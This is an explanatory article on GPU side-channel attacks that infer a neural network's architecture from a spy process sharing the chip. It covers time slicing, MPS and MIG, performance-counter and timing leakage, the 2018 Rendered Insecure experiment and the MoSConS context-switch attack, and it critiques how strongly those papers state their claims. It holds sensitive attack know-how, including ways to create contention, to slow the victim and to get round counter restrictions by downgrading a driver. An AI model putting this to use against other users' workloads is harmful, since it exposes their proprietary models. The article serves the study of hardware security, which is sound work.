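# Inferring neural network architectures from another process on the same GPU

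## How a GPU runs a neural network and what another process can observe

Inferring a neural network's architecture from another process on the same graphics processing unit (GPU) is a side-channel attack. A side channel leaks information about a computation through by-products, such as its running time or cache use, rather than through its output. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in deep learning, and when two programs share one, each changes how fast the other runs and what the hardware counts while it runs. Someone who controls one program, called the spy, can measure these changes and use them to infer the architecture of the network running in the other, called the victim.

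The target is the network's architecture, meaning the types, order and sizes of its layers and how they connect. Many of these are hyperparameters, such as filter size or the number of neurons, which a designer fixes before training. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of the wider field, distinguishes the architecture from two other possible targets, the trained weights and users' inputs. On GPUs, this research dates back to *Rendered Insecure* (2018), in which Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues described what they believed to be the first general side-channel attacks on these chips, including one against a neural network.

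### From layers to kernels

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights called filters slide over an image-like array. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces one channel of the output, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 output channels. A pooling layer has no weights and shrinks the array, for instance by keeping only the largest number in every two-by-two block. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input.

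Deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch translate each layer into one or a few kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU in many threads at once. Putting an image through a network therefore means launching a sequence of kernels, and for most image networks the next image triggers the same sequence. Training adds kernels that compute corrections to the weights, and it repeats the whole cycle many thousands of times. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, points out that this repetition helps an attacker, because one who misses the pattern once can try again on the next pass through the training data.

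On NVIDIA hardware, the part of a program that runs on the CPU puts kernels into a stream, a queue that preserves their order. Each kernel's threads are grouped into blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to one of its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the computing. Inside an SM, threads run in groups of 32 called warps, which carry out the same instruction on different data. All of a program's kernels normally belong to one context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, with its own address space.

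Each SM has a small, fast L1 cache. All the SMs share a larger L2 cache and the global memory, which holds gigabytes but responds slowly. Naghibijouybari and colleagues give the Tesla K40 as a typical case, with 15 SMs, 1.5 MB of L2 cache and 12 GB of global memory. A convolution kernel reads its input and weights from global memory through these caches, does the arithmetic and writes the output back for the next layer's kernel to read. A layer with a large output moves a lot of data through the L2 cache and the memory bus, while a layer with many weights and few outputs produces a different pattern of traffic. Any other program on the GPU uses the same L2 cache and bus.

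### Time slicing, MPS and MIG

One program often leaves much of a GPU idle, so operators run several on the same chip. NVIDIA, which dominates the market, offers three ways to do this.

By default, programs share a GPU by time slicing. The GPU gives the whole chip to one context for a short period, the time slice, and then performs a context switch, in which it saves that program's state and loads the next one's. Kernels from different contexts cannot run at the same moment, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, part of its documentation on GPU sharing. Kim and colleagues describe how the driver bundles each program's queued work and keeps a list of the bundles. A hardware scheduler cycles through the list, activating one bundle at a time for a slice that they measured at no more than about two milliseconds. The programs therefore take turns using the SMs, the caches and the memory bus, and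 the spy waits longer when the victim's slice is longer. Any data the spy left in the L2 cache may be gone by its next turn.

Cloud operators can use the same mechanism through Kubernetes, a system that distributes software over many machines. An administrator can, for example, declare four replicas of one GPU and assign them to four users. Each replica is only a place in the queue. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that the replicas have no memory or fault isolation from one another, and that a user who requests two of them is not guaranteed twice the computing power. The lack of memory isolation means that no user has a reserved portion of the memory. It does not let one user read another's arrays, because each context still has its own address space, as NVIDIA's *Concepts* explains.

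The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on the GPU at the same time. An administrator can cap the share of the chip each program can use, but according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, the cap does not reserve any of the chip for that program, and kernels from different programs may run on the same SM. The programs also share the scheduling hardware, caches, and memory capacity and bandwidth.

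Wang and Oswald (2024) write in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that MPS lacks address-space isolation and is unsuitable for systems with several tenants, while NVIDIA describes the address spaces as fully isolated. The disagreement is most likely due to the age of the hardware, since programs under MPS shared an address space on GPUs before the Volta generation. It matters little for the attacks considered here, because a spy can measure contention (the slowdown or other change that one program causes in another by using the same hardware) without reading the victim's memory.

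Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on data-center GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards, divides the chip into up to seven hardware partitions. Each has its own L2 cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so one user's program should run at a steady speed "even if other tasks are thrashing their own caches", according to NVIDIA. The smallest partition of a 40 GB A100 has 5 GB of memory and one-seventh of the SMs. Different users' programs can still share hardware within a partition if an operator uses time slicing or subdivides the partition into compute instances, which have separate SMs but shared memory. Users in different partitions also share one driver and, on one recent chip, the counters that govern the movement of memory pages. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) exploited the leak from these counters in *PAGE404*.

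| | Time slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both programs run at the same moment? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What each program has to itself | Address space | Address space | Address space, SMs, L2 cache banks, memory capacity and bandwidth |
| What both programs use | The whole chip, in turn, and the schedule | SMs, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth, scheduling hardware | The driver, and some memory-management hardware |

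### What the attacker can and cannot do

The spy in these studies is an ordinary program. Naghibijouybari and colleagues give it only normal user permissions. Kim and colleagues likewise assume no elevated rights and no cooperation from the victim, on a machine with every security patch installed. The spy exploits no bug and cannot open the victim's memory or files. In the terms of Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker's access is remote rather than physical, meaning the attacker does not probe the machine in person.

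The attack assumes that the spy already runs on the victim's GPU. Naghibijouybari and colleagues did not address how it gets there, because they considered that a problem earlier research on cloud computing had dealt with. By default, an MPS server accepts programs from only one Linux user. Different users can share a server if the administrator starts it in a special multi-user mode, but NVIDIA tells administrators to check first that they can safely disregard isolation between users. An attack that needs MPS therefore applies to platforms that have turned this mode on or that run several customers' jobs under a single account, but not to every shared machine.

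Most attacks also need preparation, and the phases Kim and colleagues describe are typical of the field. The attacker first runs candidate networks alongside the spy on a GPU the attacker controls, and records the spy's measurements. Kim and colleagues used 20 networks, with 100 passes through a training set for each. The attacker then trains a classifier on the recordings. Later the spy runs alongside the real victim, and the classifier processes the new measurements offline. Kim and colleagues tuned a separate spy for each of the three GPU models they tested, so an attacker has to know or guess the victim's hardware. The attacker presumably also has to know or guess the victim's software versions, since these affect which kernels run for each layer.

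### Counters, resource reports and timing

Naghibijouybari and colleagues identified three sources from which a spy can draw its measurements, and later work has largely stayed with them.

Performance counters are hardware tallies of events. They exist so that developers can find out why a program is slow, and NVIDIA's profiling tools read them through a programming interface called CUPTI. In the 2018 paper the useful ones fall into five groups:

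- memory, such as the number of reads from and writes to global memory
- instructions, including how many a kernel executed and why it stalled
- use of the SMs' arithmetic units
- traffic and hit rates in the L2 cache
- the texture cache, a store originally meant for image surfaces

Wang and Oswald observe that GPUs expose such counters more openly than ordinary processors do. The driver's settings determine which users may read them, and administrators can tighten those settings.

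A program with normal permissions can read the counters for its own kernels only, but the victim's work changes the spy's counts. Suppose the spy reads an array, which leaves a copy of it in the L2 cache. The victim then runs a layer whose data push part of the copy out. When the spy reads the array again, some of the reads miss the cache and go to global memory, and the spy's counters record the misses. More data in the victim's layer means more misses, so the spy can use the miss count as a rough measure of how much memory the victim used.

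Interfaces that report resource use provide cruder information. Any program can query how much GPU memory is free, so that it can check whether its own data will fit. A spy can repeat the query to learn when another program allocates or releases memory, and how much. On a desktop machine, Naghibijouybari and colleagues could recognise the password box on Facebook's sign-in page from the 1,024 KB of GPU memory that the browser allocated to draw it. The sizes of a neural network's arrays are also informative, but if a framework reserves one large pool at the start and divides it up internally, the spy learns little more than the pool's size.

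A spy needs only a clock to measure how the victim affects the running time of the spy's own work. Under MPS, the spy repeats a fixed piece of work, which takes longer when the victim's kernels compete for the same cache or bus. Under time slicing, if the spy's kernel is too long for one slice, the GPU interrupts it to run the victim, so its total time includes the victim's slice. The time-slicing method works even if the spy only runs an empty loop, as Kim and colleagues' spy does. No permission setting prevents this timing, since a program must be able to tell how long its own work took.

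All three sources provide only coarse measurements. On ordinary processors, attackers have long recovered secrets by checking which individual cache locations a victim touched. Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered this close to impossible on a GPU, where thousands of threads share small caches and nobody can tell which thread caused which miss, so they used totals over a period instead. The attacker wants to know each layer's shape, which largely determines its total traffic, so totals are useful even though they reveal little about any single number in the victim's data.

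### An example from VGG-16

The image classifier VGG-16 illustrates which totals help. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG family, which uses very small (3×3) filters and owes its accuracy to depth, with 16 to 19 weight layers in the best versions. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, 3 fully connected layers, and 138 million parameters. The layer table in *VGGNet* (2014) gives the shapes used below.

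The work in a convolutional layer follows from a formula in Johnson (2020), in *CNN Architectures*, a university lecture:

multiply-adds = (output channels × output height × output width) × (input channels × filter height × filter width)

The first bracket is the number of output values, and the second is the number of products that go into each. Take the second and fourth convolutions in VGG-16:

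| | Second convolution | Fourth convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output channels | 64 and 64 | 128 and 128 |
| Output height × width | 224 × 224 | 112 × 112 |
| Output values | 3,211,264 | 1,605,632 |
| Multiply-adds per output value | 576 | 1,152 |
| Multiply-adds in total | 1,849,688,064 | 1,849,688,064 |
| Weights | 36,864 | 147,456 |
| Least possible memory traffic | 25.8 MB | 13.4 MB |

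The totals are exactly equal because halving the height and width leaves a quarter of the positions, while doubling the input and output channels quadruples the work at each position. A spy that could measure only the amount of arithmetic could not distinguish the two layers.

The memory traffic of the second and fourth convolutions differs by a factor of almost two. The last row of the table assumes four bytes per number and counts one read of the input, one read of the weights and one write of the output. The second convolution has to move 25.8 MB for its 1.85 billion multiply-adds. The fourth has to move only 13.4 MB, even though it has four times as many weights, because the weights add little traffic compared with the input and output arrays.

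Real measurements are messier because kernels often read the same data more than once, and libraries may choose a convolution method with fewer multiplications for one layer and not for another. Cache size also affects the measurements. Wang and Oswald list 6 MB of L2 cache for NVIDIA's V100 and 50 MB for its H100. With a single image, everything either layer touches would fit into the H100's cache, so much of the difference might never reach the global-memory counters, though it should still appear in the L2 ones. The batch size, the number of images that go through the network together, adds another ambiguity. Two images in the fourth convolution produce as many output values as one image in the second, but they require twice the arithmetic. Neither quantity is enough alone, so the studies collect several at once and use a classifier to find the combination that fits.

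Different types of layer are much easier to tell apart. The pooling layer after VGG-16's second convolution reads the same 3.2 million values that the convolution wrote, but it needs only a few million comparisons, while the convolution needed nearly two billion multiply-adds. Fully connected layers also do little arithmetic for the amount of data they read. Johnson works through AlexNet, an older and smaller network, whose first fully connected layer has about 37.7 million weights and uses each of them once per image. At four bytes per weight, the layer reads 151 MB to do 38 million multiply-adds. AlexNet's second convolution does 224 million multiply-adds with 307,000 weights.

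### Fingerprinting, reconstruction and theft of weights

Papers in this field use "model recovery", "model extraction" or "stealing" for results of very different strength, so it helps to check what the attacker obtains.

In fingerprinting, the attacker has a list of known networks and decides which of them the victim is running. Kim and colleagues call their experiment a model recovery attack, but it is fingerprinting because the classifier picks one name out of 20. If it correctly picks VGG-16, the attacker can look up every hyperparameter in the published paper. Fingerprinting cannot identify a network that is not on the list. The classifier will give a private design one of the 20 names too, and unless the researchers built in a way to answer "none of these", nothing in the output shows that the name is wrong. Private designs are presumably the most worth stealing, since the architecture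 of a network like VGG-16 has been public since 2014.

Reconstruction means recovering the layers and hyperparameters of a network that need not be on a list of known candidates. The attacker has to find the boundaries between layers, identify each layer's type, and estimate its hyperparameters. Errors accumulate because a missed layer shifts the position of every later layer. Prior profiling is still necessary, but the attacker profiles the behaviour of layer types, hoping that each type behaves similarly in networks nobody has profiled. Some experiments fall between reconstruction and picking a network from a list, recovering one hyperparameter of a network whose general form the attacker already knows.

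A network's weights are much harder to steal this way than its architecture. The architecture of VGG-16 fits in a short table, but the network has 138 million weights, and totals such as cache misses depend on how many weights a layer has and hardly at all on their values. The BarraCUDA attack recovered the weights of convolutional layers from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, but it requires a probe close to the chip, so software alone can't carry it out. An attacker who has learned an architecture from a shared GPU would still have to train the network.

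### How the studies measure success

Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, is the simplest score for fingerprinting. Some papers also give top-3 accuracy, which counts a guess as right if the true answer is among the classifier's three top guesses. Readers need to know the number of candidates to interpret either figure. A single random guess is right 5% of the time with 20 equally common candidates and half the time with two.

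Many papers prefer the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For a given network, precision is the share of the classifier's "VGG-16" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of true VGG-16 runs that the classifier found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 50 runs of VGG-16, and the classifier labels 60 runs as VGG-16, 45 of them correctly. Precision is 45/60, or 0.75, recall is 45/50, or 0.90, and the F1 score is 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot score well by giving every run the same label. Papers usually average the scores over all candidates, which can hide a pair of similar networks that the classifier keeps confusing. Eight of the 20 candidates in Kim and colleagues' list belong to the VGG family, and some of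 these differ by only two or three layers.

The layer error rate measures how far a predicted sequence of layers is from the true one. It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one, divided by the length of the true sequence. For example, VGG-16 begins with two convolutions, a pooling layer, two more convolutions and another pooling layer. A prediction that omits one of the first two convolutions and mistakes the last pooling layer for a convolution needs two corrections in six layers, an error rate of 0.33. The rate can exceed 1 if the prediction contains many extra layers. It covers only layer types, so a prediction could have an error rate of zero and still get every filter count wrong. Careful studies therefore score the hyperparameters separately.

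These numbers mean little without the test conditions. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, training the classifier on nine-tenths of the recordings and testing it on the rest, ten times, with a different tenth held out each time. This keeps training and test recordings apart, but both still come from the same machine and the same set of candidates. Kim and colleagues also tested on victims that trained on images absent from the profiling runs. Testing on a network design absent from the classifier's training data is harder still, and only that test bears directly on reconstruction.

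## The 2018 experiment: a spy reads its own performance counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues carried out four attacks in *Rendered Insecure*, three on web browsing and one on a neural network. In the neural network attack, the spy used only the performance counters for its own kernels to try to infer how many neurons the network's input layer had. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 86.6%.

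### How the spy creates contention

Both programs used CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, and ran at the same time under MPS. The spy kept at least one thread block on every SM because some counters cover only a single SM, and a program can compete for an SM's L1 cache and arithmetic units only if it has threads there.

The authors already knew how to arrange this from work on covert channels, in which two programs cooperate to pass messages through contention for shared hardware. According to the abstract of the dissertation *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, Naghibijouybari reverse engineered the hardware scheduler to place two programs together, then sent more than four million bits per second between them without errors.

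Once in place, the spy's warps compete with the victim for several resources at once. Some read data that occupy different parts of the caches, and record misses when the victim's data displace the spy's. Others access global memory, where both programs' requests pass through the same memory controllers. This competition makes the spy take longer to move the same number of bytes, which lowers its throughput.

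A third group of warps does arithmetic. An SM has a fixed number of units for each kind of operation, and in every cycle its schedulers select instructions from the warps that are ready. If the victim's warps occupy the units, the spy's warps must wait. The issue-stall counters record this waiting, along with reasons such as missing data or an unfinished earlier instruction.

The spy repeats the same work in every kernel, so large changes in its readings most likely come from the victim. One reading is weak evidence of the victim's size, because a small network and a large one can cause similar contention at a given instant. The spy therefore launches several hundred short kernels in a row, enough to cover one whole run of a victim kernel. It collects the counter values at the end of each short kernel, which gives a time series for every counter. A larger input layer changes both the strength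 of the disturbance and how it varies over time.

### Why the authors used totals

On ordinary processors, the standard cache attack is prime and probe. The attacker fills a small group of cache slots, called a set, with its own data, waits, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program has used the set in the meantime. Because an address in memory determines which set its data go into, the attacker learns roughly which addresses the victim used. In some encryption programs, those addresses depend on the secret key.

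Naghibijouybari and colleagues thought this impractical on GPUs, mainly because almost any thread could have caused a given cache miss. The hardware also switches constantly between warps to hide memory latency, which makes the problem worse.

They also pointed out that branches in a program leak much less information on a GPU. On an ordinary processor, an attacker can sometimes detect whether a program took the "if" or the "else" path. On a GPU, the threads of a warp execute together, so when they need to take different paths, the warp executes both.

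The researchers had used fine-grained contention successfully in their covert channels, where the sender produced a regular pattern that the receiver expected. A victim does not cooperate like this, and they judged the same signals too noisy for spying.

Later work showed that fine-grained cache measurements were possible after all, although the 2018 experiment did not need them. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), the researchers ran the spy on one GPU and the victim on another in the same machine. They worked out the structure of the L2 cache and recorded the pattern of hits and misses over time, which they call a memorygram. From it they identified the number of neurons in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output). They call this a "simple" model extraction attack, and it also recovers only one number.

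### The victim program and the recordings

The victim was a program from Rodinia, a benchmark suite for GPUs and other processors. According to Rodinia's *Back Propogation*, the program trains the weights of a layered network in two phases. The forward phase carries values from the input layer to the output layer, and the backward phase carries the output error back through the network and adjusts the weights. Rodinia's developers adapted the code from an example that accompanies Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*.

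The Rodinia program's network is very small. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, maintains a version with 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron. If the CUDA version used in the experiment had the same sizes, 64 input neurons would give 1,024 weights between the input and hidden layers, and 65,536 would give 1,048,576. At four bytes each, these weights would take up between 4 KB and 4 MB. A Tesla K40's 1.5 MB L2 cache could hold the smallest network but not the largest. VGG-16 has about 130 times as many weights as the largest of these networks, and it has convolutional and pooling layers, which the Rodinia program lacks.

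Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied only the size of the input layer, from 64 to 65,536 neurons, and made ten recordings at each size, each covering 100 spy kernels. They presented the attack as a threat to cloud computing but reported results for only one graphics card, the desktop GeForce GTX 745. They confirmed that the vulnerabilities also exist on a Tesla K40 and a Titan V, without giving accuracy figures for either.

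The researchers gave the classifier summary statistics for each counter's series instead of the raw series. These statistics were the minimum, maximum, slope, average, standard deviation, skew and kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a set of values is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from a few extreme values.

To see why these two are useful, suppose (with invented numbers) that the spy has 1,000 cache misses per kernel when the GPU is otherwise idle and 1,500 while the victim is running.

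| | Victim runs during 10 of 100 spy kernels | Victim runs during 50 of 100 spy kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean misses | 1,050 | 1,250 |
| Standard deviation | 150 | 250 |
| Skew | 2.7 | 0 |

If the victim caused twice as many extra misses during the same ten kernels, the mean and standard deviation would rise, but the skew would still be 2.7. In this simplified case, the skew depends only on how much of the recording the victim takes up, while the mean also depends on how many extra misses the victim causes per kernel.

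### Results

The experiment compared three standard classifiers using tenfold cross-validation. Naive Bayes estimates how likely each statistic is for each input size and combines the estimates as if the statistics were independent. The nearest-neighbour method finds the three most similar recordings in the training data and uses their labels to classify the new one. The random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

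| Classifier | F1 score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 80.0% (18.5) | 81.0% (16.1) | 80.0% (21.6) |
| Three nearest neighbours | 86.6% (6.6) | 88.6% (13.1) | 86.3% (7.8) |
| Random forest | 85.5% (9.2) | 87.3% (16.3) | 85.0% (5.3) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations, presumably across the input sizes. Recall for Naive Bayes has a standard deviation of 21.6 points, so it must have recognised some sizes much better than others.

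The paper gives the range of sizes but not how many there were, which makes the scores harder to judge. The average recalls of 80.0%, 85.0% and 86.3% would fit eight sizes with ten recordings each, since they match 64, 68 and 69 correct answers out of 80. If so, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time, and the spy clearly obtained real information. The two best classifiers would differ by a single recording, which is little reason to prefer one to the other.

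Eight sizes would also make the classifier's task fairly coarse. The largest input layer is 1,024 times the size of the smallest, so each size would be about 2.7 times the one before it, on average. The tests included no sizes that were missing from the training data, and the paper reports no trial of this attack with a third program on the GPU.

These were the most informative counters:

| Counter | Useful statistics |
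|---|---|
| Write transactions to global memory | Skew, standard deviation, mean, kurtosis |
| Read requests to parts of the memory chips | Skew, kurtosis |
| Throughput of the unified cache | Skew, standard deviation |
| Issue stalls | Skew, standard deviation |
| Read and write misses in the L2 cache | Kurtosis |

The list includes the skew, the kurtosis or both for every counter, but the mean for only one. The shape of the disturbance over time was apparently more useful than its average strength. This may be because the classifier relied heavily on how long the victim ran, since a larger input layer takes longer to process. If so, a spy with only a clock might have done almost as well, but the experiment did not compare timing with the counters.

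### One number in a small program

The authors claimed much more than this result shows. They wrote in the abstract that the spy can derive a network's "internal parameters", and in the introduction that it can "reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network with high accuracy". They titled the section on the experiment "Neural Network Model Recovery". But they measured only the number of input neurons. The spy did not determine the number, types or order of the network's layers, or the size of the hidden layer. None of these varied in the experiment as they described it, so the data could not have shown whether the spy could detect them.

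The size of the input layer is also one of the less secret facts about a network, because it usually follows from the form of the data. VGG-16 takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so anyone who knows the image format can work out that it has 150,528 input values without a side channel. The number and sizes of the hidden layers reveal much more about a designer's choices.

The experiment falls between fingerprinting and reconstruction. It established that a victim's network can leave a recognisable trace in another program's counters. It did not show whether an attacker could separate the traces of many different layers that run one after another, which reconstruction requires.

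Later accounts kept the stronger wording. Ober (2018) wrote the university's press release, *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy*, and gave the number of neurons in one layer as an example of what the spy extracts. That is close to what was measured, but Ober called the victim a "deep neural network", which poorly describes a program with one hidden layer. The dissertation abstract repeats the phrase about reconstructing the internal structure.

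*Microarchitectural Attacks in Heterogeneous Systems*, a 2022 survey by Naghibijouybari, Mohammadian Koruyeh and Abu-Ghazaleh, revisits the experiment. Two of the three were also authors on the 2018 paper. The survey lists the attacker's goal as "DNN model extraction", where DNN stands for deep neural network. It states that contention depends on the size of the input layer "or other parameters" and that the leakage allows a spy to extract the model. Other parameters plausibly affect contention, but the 2018 experiment includes no measurements of them.

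### What the journal version added

*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the 2018 paper, is more careful in one passage. It calls the neural network attack a "proof of concept" and says its authors believe the same principles could extend to arbitrary machine learning models. The introduction still promises reconstruction of the network's internal structure. The victim, the range of input sizes, the number of recordings and every figure in the results table are the same as in the 2018 paper.

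The authors ranked the statistics by information gain, which measures how much knowing a statistic reduces uncertainty about the input size, and kept the top 20. They had expected memory and cache counters to react most strongly to another program, but issue stalls also ranked highly because they reflect competition for both arithmetic units and memory. The article does not make clear whether the authors ranked the statistics on all the recordings before cross-validation. If they did, the test recordings influenced the choice, and the published scores are probably a little too high.

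After the attack was disclosed, NVIDIA released a driver update that lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters. Kim and colleagues now classify the attack as one that needs privileged access. The 2018 paper proposed limiting how often or how precisely programs can read such information, but tested these limits only against an attack that recognizes websites from memory reports.

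The other addition to the neural network attack is a paragraph about GPUs without MPS, where the two programs take turns. Naghibijouybari and colleagues launched many very short spy kernels, each with some memory accesses and arithmetic, so that they ran between the victim's successive kernels. Each context switch slowed the kernel that followed it, mainly through its effect on caches and memory, and the spy's readings changed with the parameters of the victim's model. They gave no accuracy figures for this and did not say which parameters they meant. The idea still matters for reconstruction because a spy that runs between a victim's kernels can take separate readings at different stages of the network.

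## Recovering layer sequences through context switches

*Leaky DNN* (Wei et al., 2020) presents MoSConS, an attack that goes beyond recovering a single number and tries to reconstruct a whole architecture, meaning the order of a network's layers and the hyperparameters of each one. The spy shares the GPU with the victim by time slicing while the victim trains a network, and the spy reads its own performance counters each time it runs.

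MoSConS depends on context switches, so it targets the default way of sharing a GPU rather than MPS, which the 2018 experiment used. Kim and colleagues explain that programs under MPS run inside one context that belongs to the MPS server, and the GPU does not need to switch contexts to move between their work.

### What the victim leaves behind

When the GPU interrupts the spy, it saves the spy's registers, which hold the numbers each thread is working on, and restores them later so that the spy's arithmetic continues correctly. It does not save the contents of the caches. During its turn, the victim displaces the spy's data from the L2 cache, and the spy's counters record the extra misses when the spy resumes. Wei and colleagues call this effect the context-switching penalty. It varies with what the victim ran, because a layer that uses little memory leaves more of the spy's data in the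 cache.

However, the miss count stops rising once the victim has pushed out all the spy's data. VGG-16's second and fourth convolutions would each replace the contents of a 1.5 MB cache many times over, so the spy could not tell them apart from a single miss count taken after a long turn. It therefore needs several counters and a series of readings, and the series also shows how long each kind of disturbance lasts.

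Published accounts differ on what leaks. Mohammadi and colleagues describe delays around the context switch and leftover register states. Kim and colleagues write that earlier attacks on neural networks needed privileged access to performance counters. Delays and counters are compatible explanations, since an emptied cache both slows the spy and raises its miss count. Leftover registers would be a much more serious flaw because they could expose the victim's actual data, but MoSConS does not need them.

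### Why slowing the victim helps

The spy gets at most one fresh reading for each of the victim's turns, and many of the victim's operations take less than a turn. A rough calculation for VGG-16 illustrates the problem, assuming a batch of 32 images and a GPU that can perform 10 trillion arithmetic operations and move 400 GB of data each second.

| | Second convolution | Pooling layer after it |
|---|---|---|
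| Work for 32 images | 118 billion operations | 514 MB of memory traffic |
| Time if it runs alone | 11.8 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Turns of 2 ms needed | 6 | 1, or parts of 2 |

The convolution would produce about six readings. The pooling layer's only reading would probably also include part of a neighbouring layer. With smaller batches or a faster GPU, several whole layers could fit into one turn.

Wei and colleagues dealt with this by slowing the victim. The spy gives the GPU extra work only to compete with the victim for time. Each of the victim's layers then takes longer, while the spy keeps taking readings at the same rate, so it gets more readings per layer. For example, if the pooling layer took four times as long, a spy that took a reading every millisecond would get about five readings from it instead of one.

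Extra readings help only if the victim makes progress between them. If every turn lasted exactly 2 ms, more competitors would make the victim wait longer between turns but would not divide its work more finely, so the pooling layer would still fit into a single turn. Actual turns vary, since the 2 ms that Kim and colleagues measured is an upper limit. The victim must also refill the caches after each interruption, so it gets less done per turn when interruptions are frequent. The benefit of slowing the victim thus depends on the scheduler, and an attacker would have to test it on each type of GPU.

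The slowdown in training is also the part of the attack that the victim is most likely to notice. But users of a shared GPU expect some delay, and to the victim, a spy's extra work looks much like another customer's job. The operator can more easily spot it because they can see how much work each program submits.

### From readings to layers

MoSConS uses a chain of trained models to infer the architecture from the readings. It uses long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a series in order and carry information forward from earlier entries. This helps because earlier readings may clarify one that is ambiguous on its own. For instance, some operations are much more likely than others to follow a convolution.

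The chain first divides the recording into iterations, each of which is one forward and backward pass over a batch of data. The GPU often has less to do between iterations, while the program prepares the next batch, so the spy's counters return towards their undisturbed values. These quiet stretches mark the boundaries between iterations.

Within an iteration, the models label each reading with the operation behind it. An operation is smaller than a layer. A framework may run one convolutional layer as three operations: a convolution, the addition of a constant to each channel (the bias), and an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consecutive readings with the same label belong to one operation, and a known pattern of operations makes up a layer. For example, a matrix multiplication followed by a bias addition suggests a fully connected layer.

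Repetition lets the attacker correct mistakes. If the classifier mislabels a given operation in 20% of iterations and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five iterations will be wrong less than 6% of the time. Voting does not help with an error that recurs in every iteration, such as a short operation that always shares a turn with a longer one. The attacker must also align the iterations before voting, or the vote will combine readings from different layers.

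An attack can identify single operations with high accuracy and still recover the wrong architecture. VGG-16 has 21 layers, counting its five pooling layers. If an attack identified each layer correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would recover the whole sequence correctly in only 34% of attempts. At 99% per layer, it would succeed in 81%.

The last stage estimates each layer's hyperparameters. The number and strength of a convolution's readings depend on its filter count, filter size and stride (the distance a filter moves between positions). They also depend on the size of the layer's input, so the estimate for one layer depends partly on the estimates for earlier ones.

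*Cache Telepathy*, an attack on CPUs that Mohammadi and colleagues review, used such relationships to reduce the possible architectures for VGG-16 from 5.4 trillion to 16. It infers the dimensions of the matrices that a convolution multiplies. If the filter matrix measures 64 by 576 and the input has 64 channels, each filter has 576/64 = 9 weights per channel and must be 3×3. The matrix also has one row per filter, so the layer has 64 output channels and the next layer must have 64 input channels.

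The *Cache Telepathy* attacker can obtain these dimensions by detecting individual calls to the victim's math library. GPU counter totals allow only estimates, and several combinations of hyperparameters may fit them. An attacker could still rule out combinations in which one layer's output doesn't match the next layer's input.

### The three test networks

Wei and colleagues tested MoSConS on a multilayer perceptron (MLP), ZFNet and VGG-16, and reported that it could recover structural information accurately. An MLP consists of fully connected layers, so the main things to recover are the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. ZFNet, a 2013 image classifier, has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. ZFNet and VGG-16 are much closer to practical networks than the one-hidden-layer program in the 2018 experiment.

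VGG-16 is the deepest of the three, but it is a weak test for some hyperparameters. All 13 of its convolutions use 3×3 filters with a stride of one, so a model that always predicted those values would be right every time. Its filter counts take only four values (64, 128, 256 and 512) and never decrease from one convolution to the next. ZFNet is a harder test of filter size and stride because its first convolution uses 7×7 filters and its second uses 5×5, both with a stride of two, while the remaining three use 3×3 filters.

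The spy also needs to have profiled similar models, and the more closely those models resemble the victim, the weaker the claim that the attack reconstructs an architecture. If the attacker has trained on many small variations of VGG-16, recovering VGG-16 is close to picking it from a list. A hyperparameter model that chooses among the values in its training data cannot return any other value, so for a private network with an unusual filter count, it would return a wrong but plausible value.

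### Which assumptions hold on current systems

Training is still repetitive, and an attacker can still observe thousands of iterations of one job. The assumption that the victim trains on a shared GPU is weaker. An organisation whose training job fills a whole GPU, or thousands of them, has little reason to share them with other users. Sharing makes more sense for small experiments, teaching and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but the architecture of a fine-tuned model is often already public.

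A network that only answers users' requests also repeats its sequence of layers. But it has no backward pass, each pass is short, and the gaps between requests are irregular. MoSConS would get fewer readings per pass and would have to change how it finds the boundaries between passes.

The assumption that the attacker knows the framework is reasonable, because a few frameworks dominate and an attacker can profile each on a rented GPU of the same type. The framework's version is harder to guess. Kim and colleagues also point out that earlier attacks on neural networks largely overlooked whether a trace stays the same when the training data change. For ordinary image networks it probably does, since a convolution does the same amount of arithmetic for any image of a given size.

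Access to the counters is the assumption least likely to hold, because a driver update after the 2018 attack restricted it. Wei and colleagues' attacker avoids the restriction by renting a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the customer has full administrative rights, and installing an older driver there. The spy needs no special rights on the victim's system, but the attacker must control a driver, whereas the 2018 spy needed only ordinary user permissions.

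Whether such a downgrade is possible depends on how the cloud operator shares the GPU:

- Kubernetes runs users' programs in containers, which use the host machine's operating system and its GPU driver. A customer in a container cannot replace that driver.
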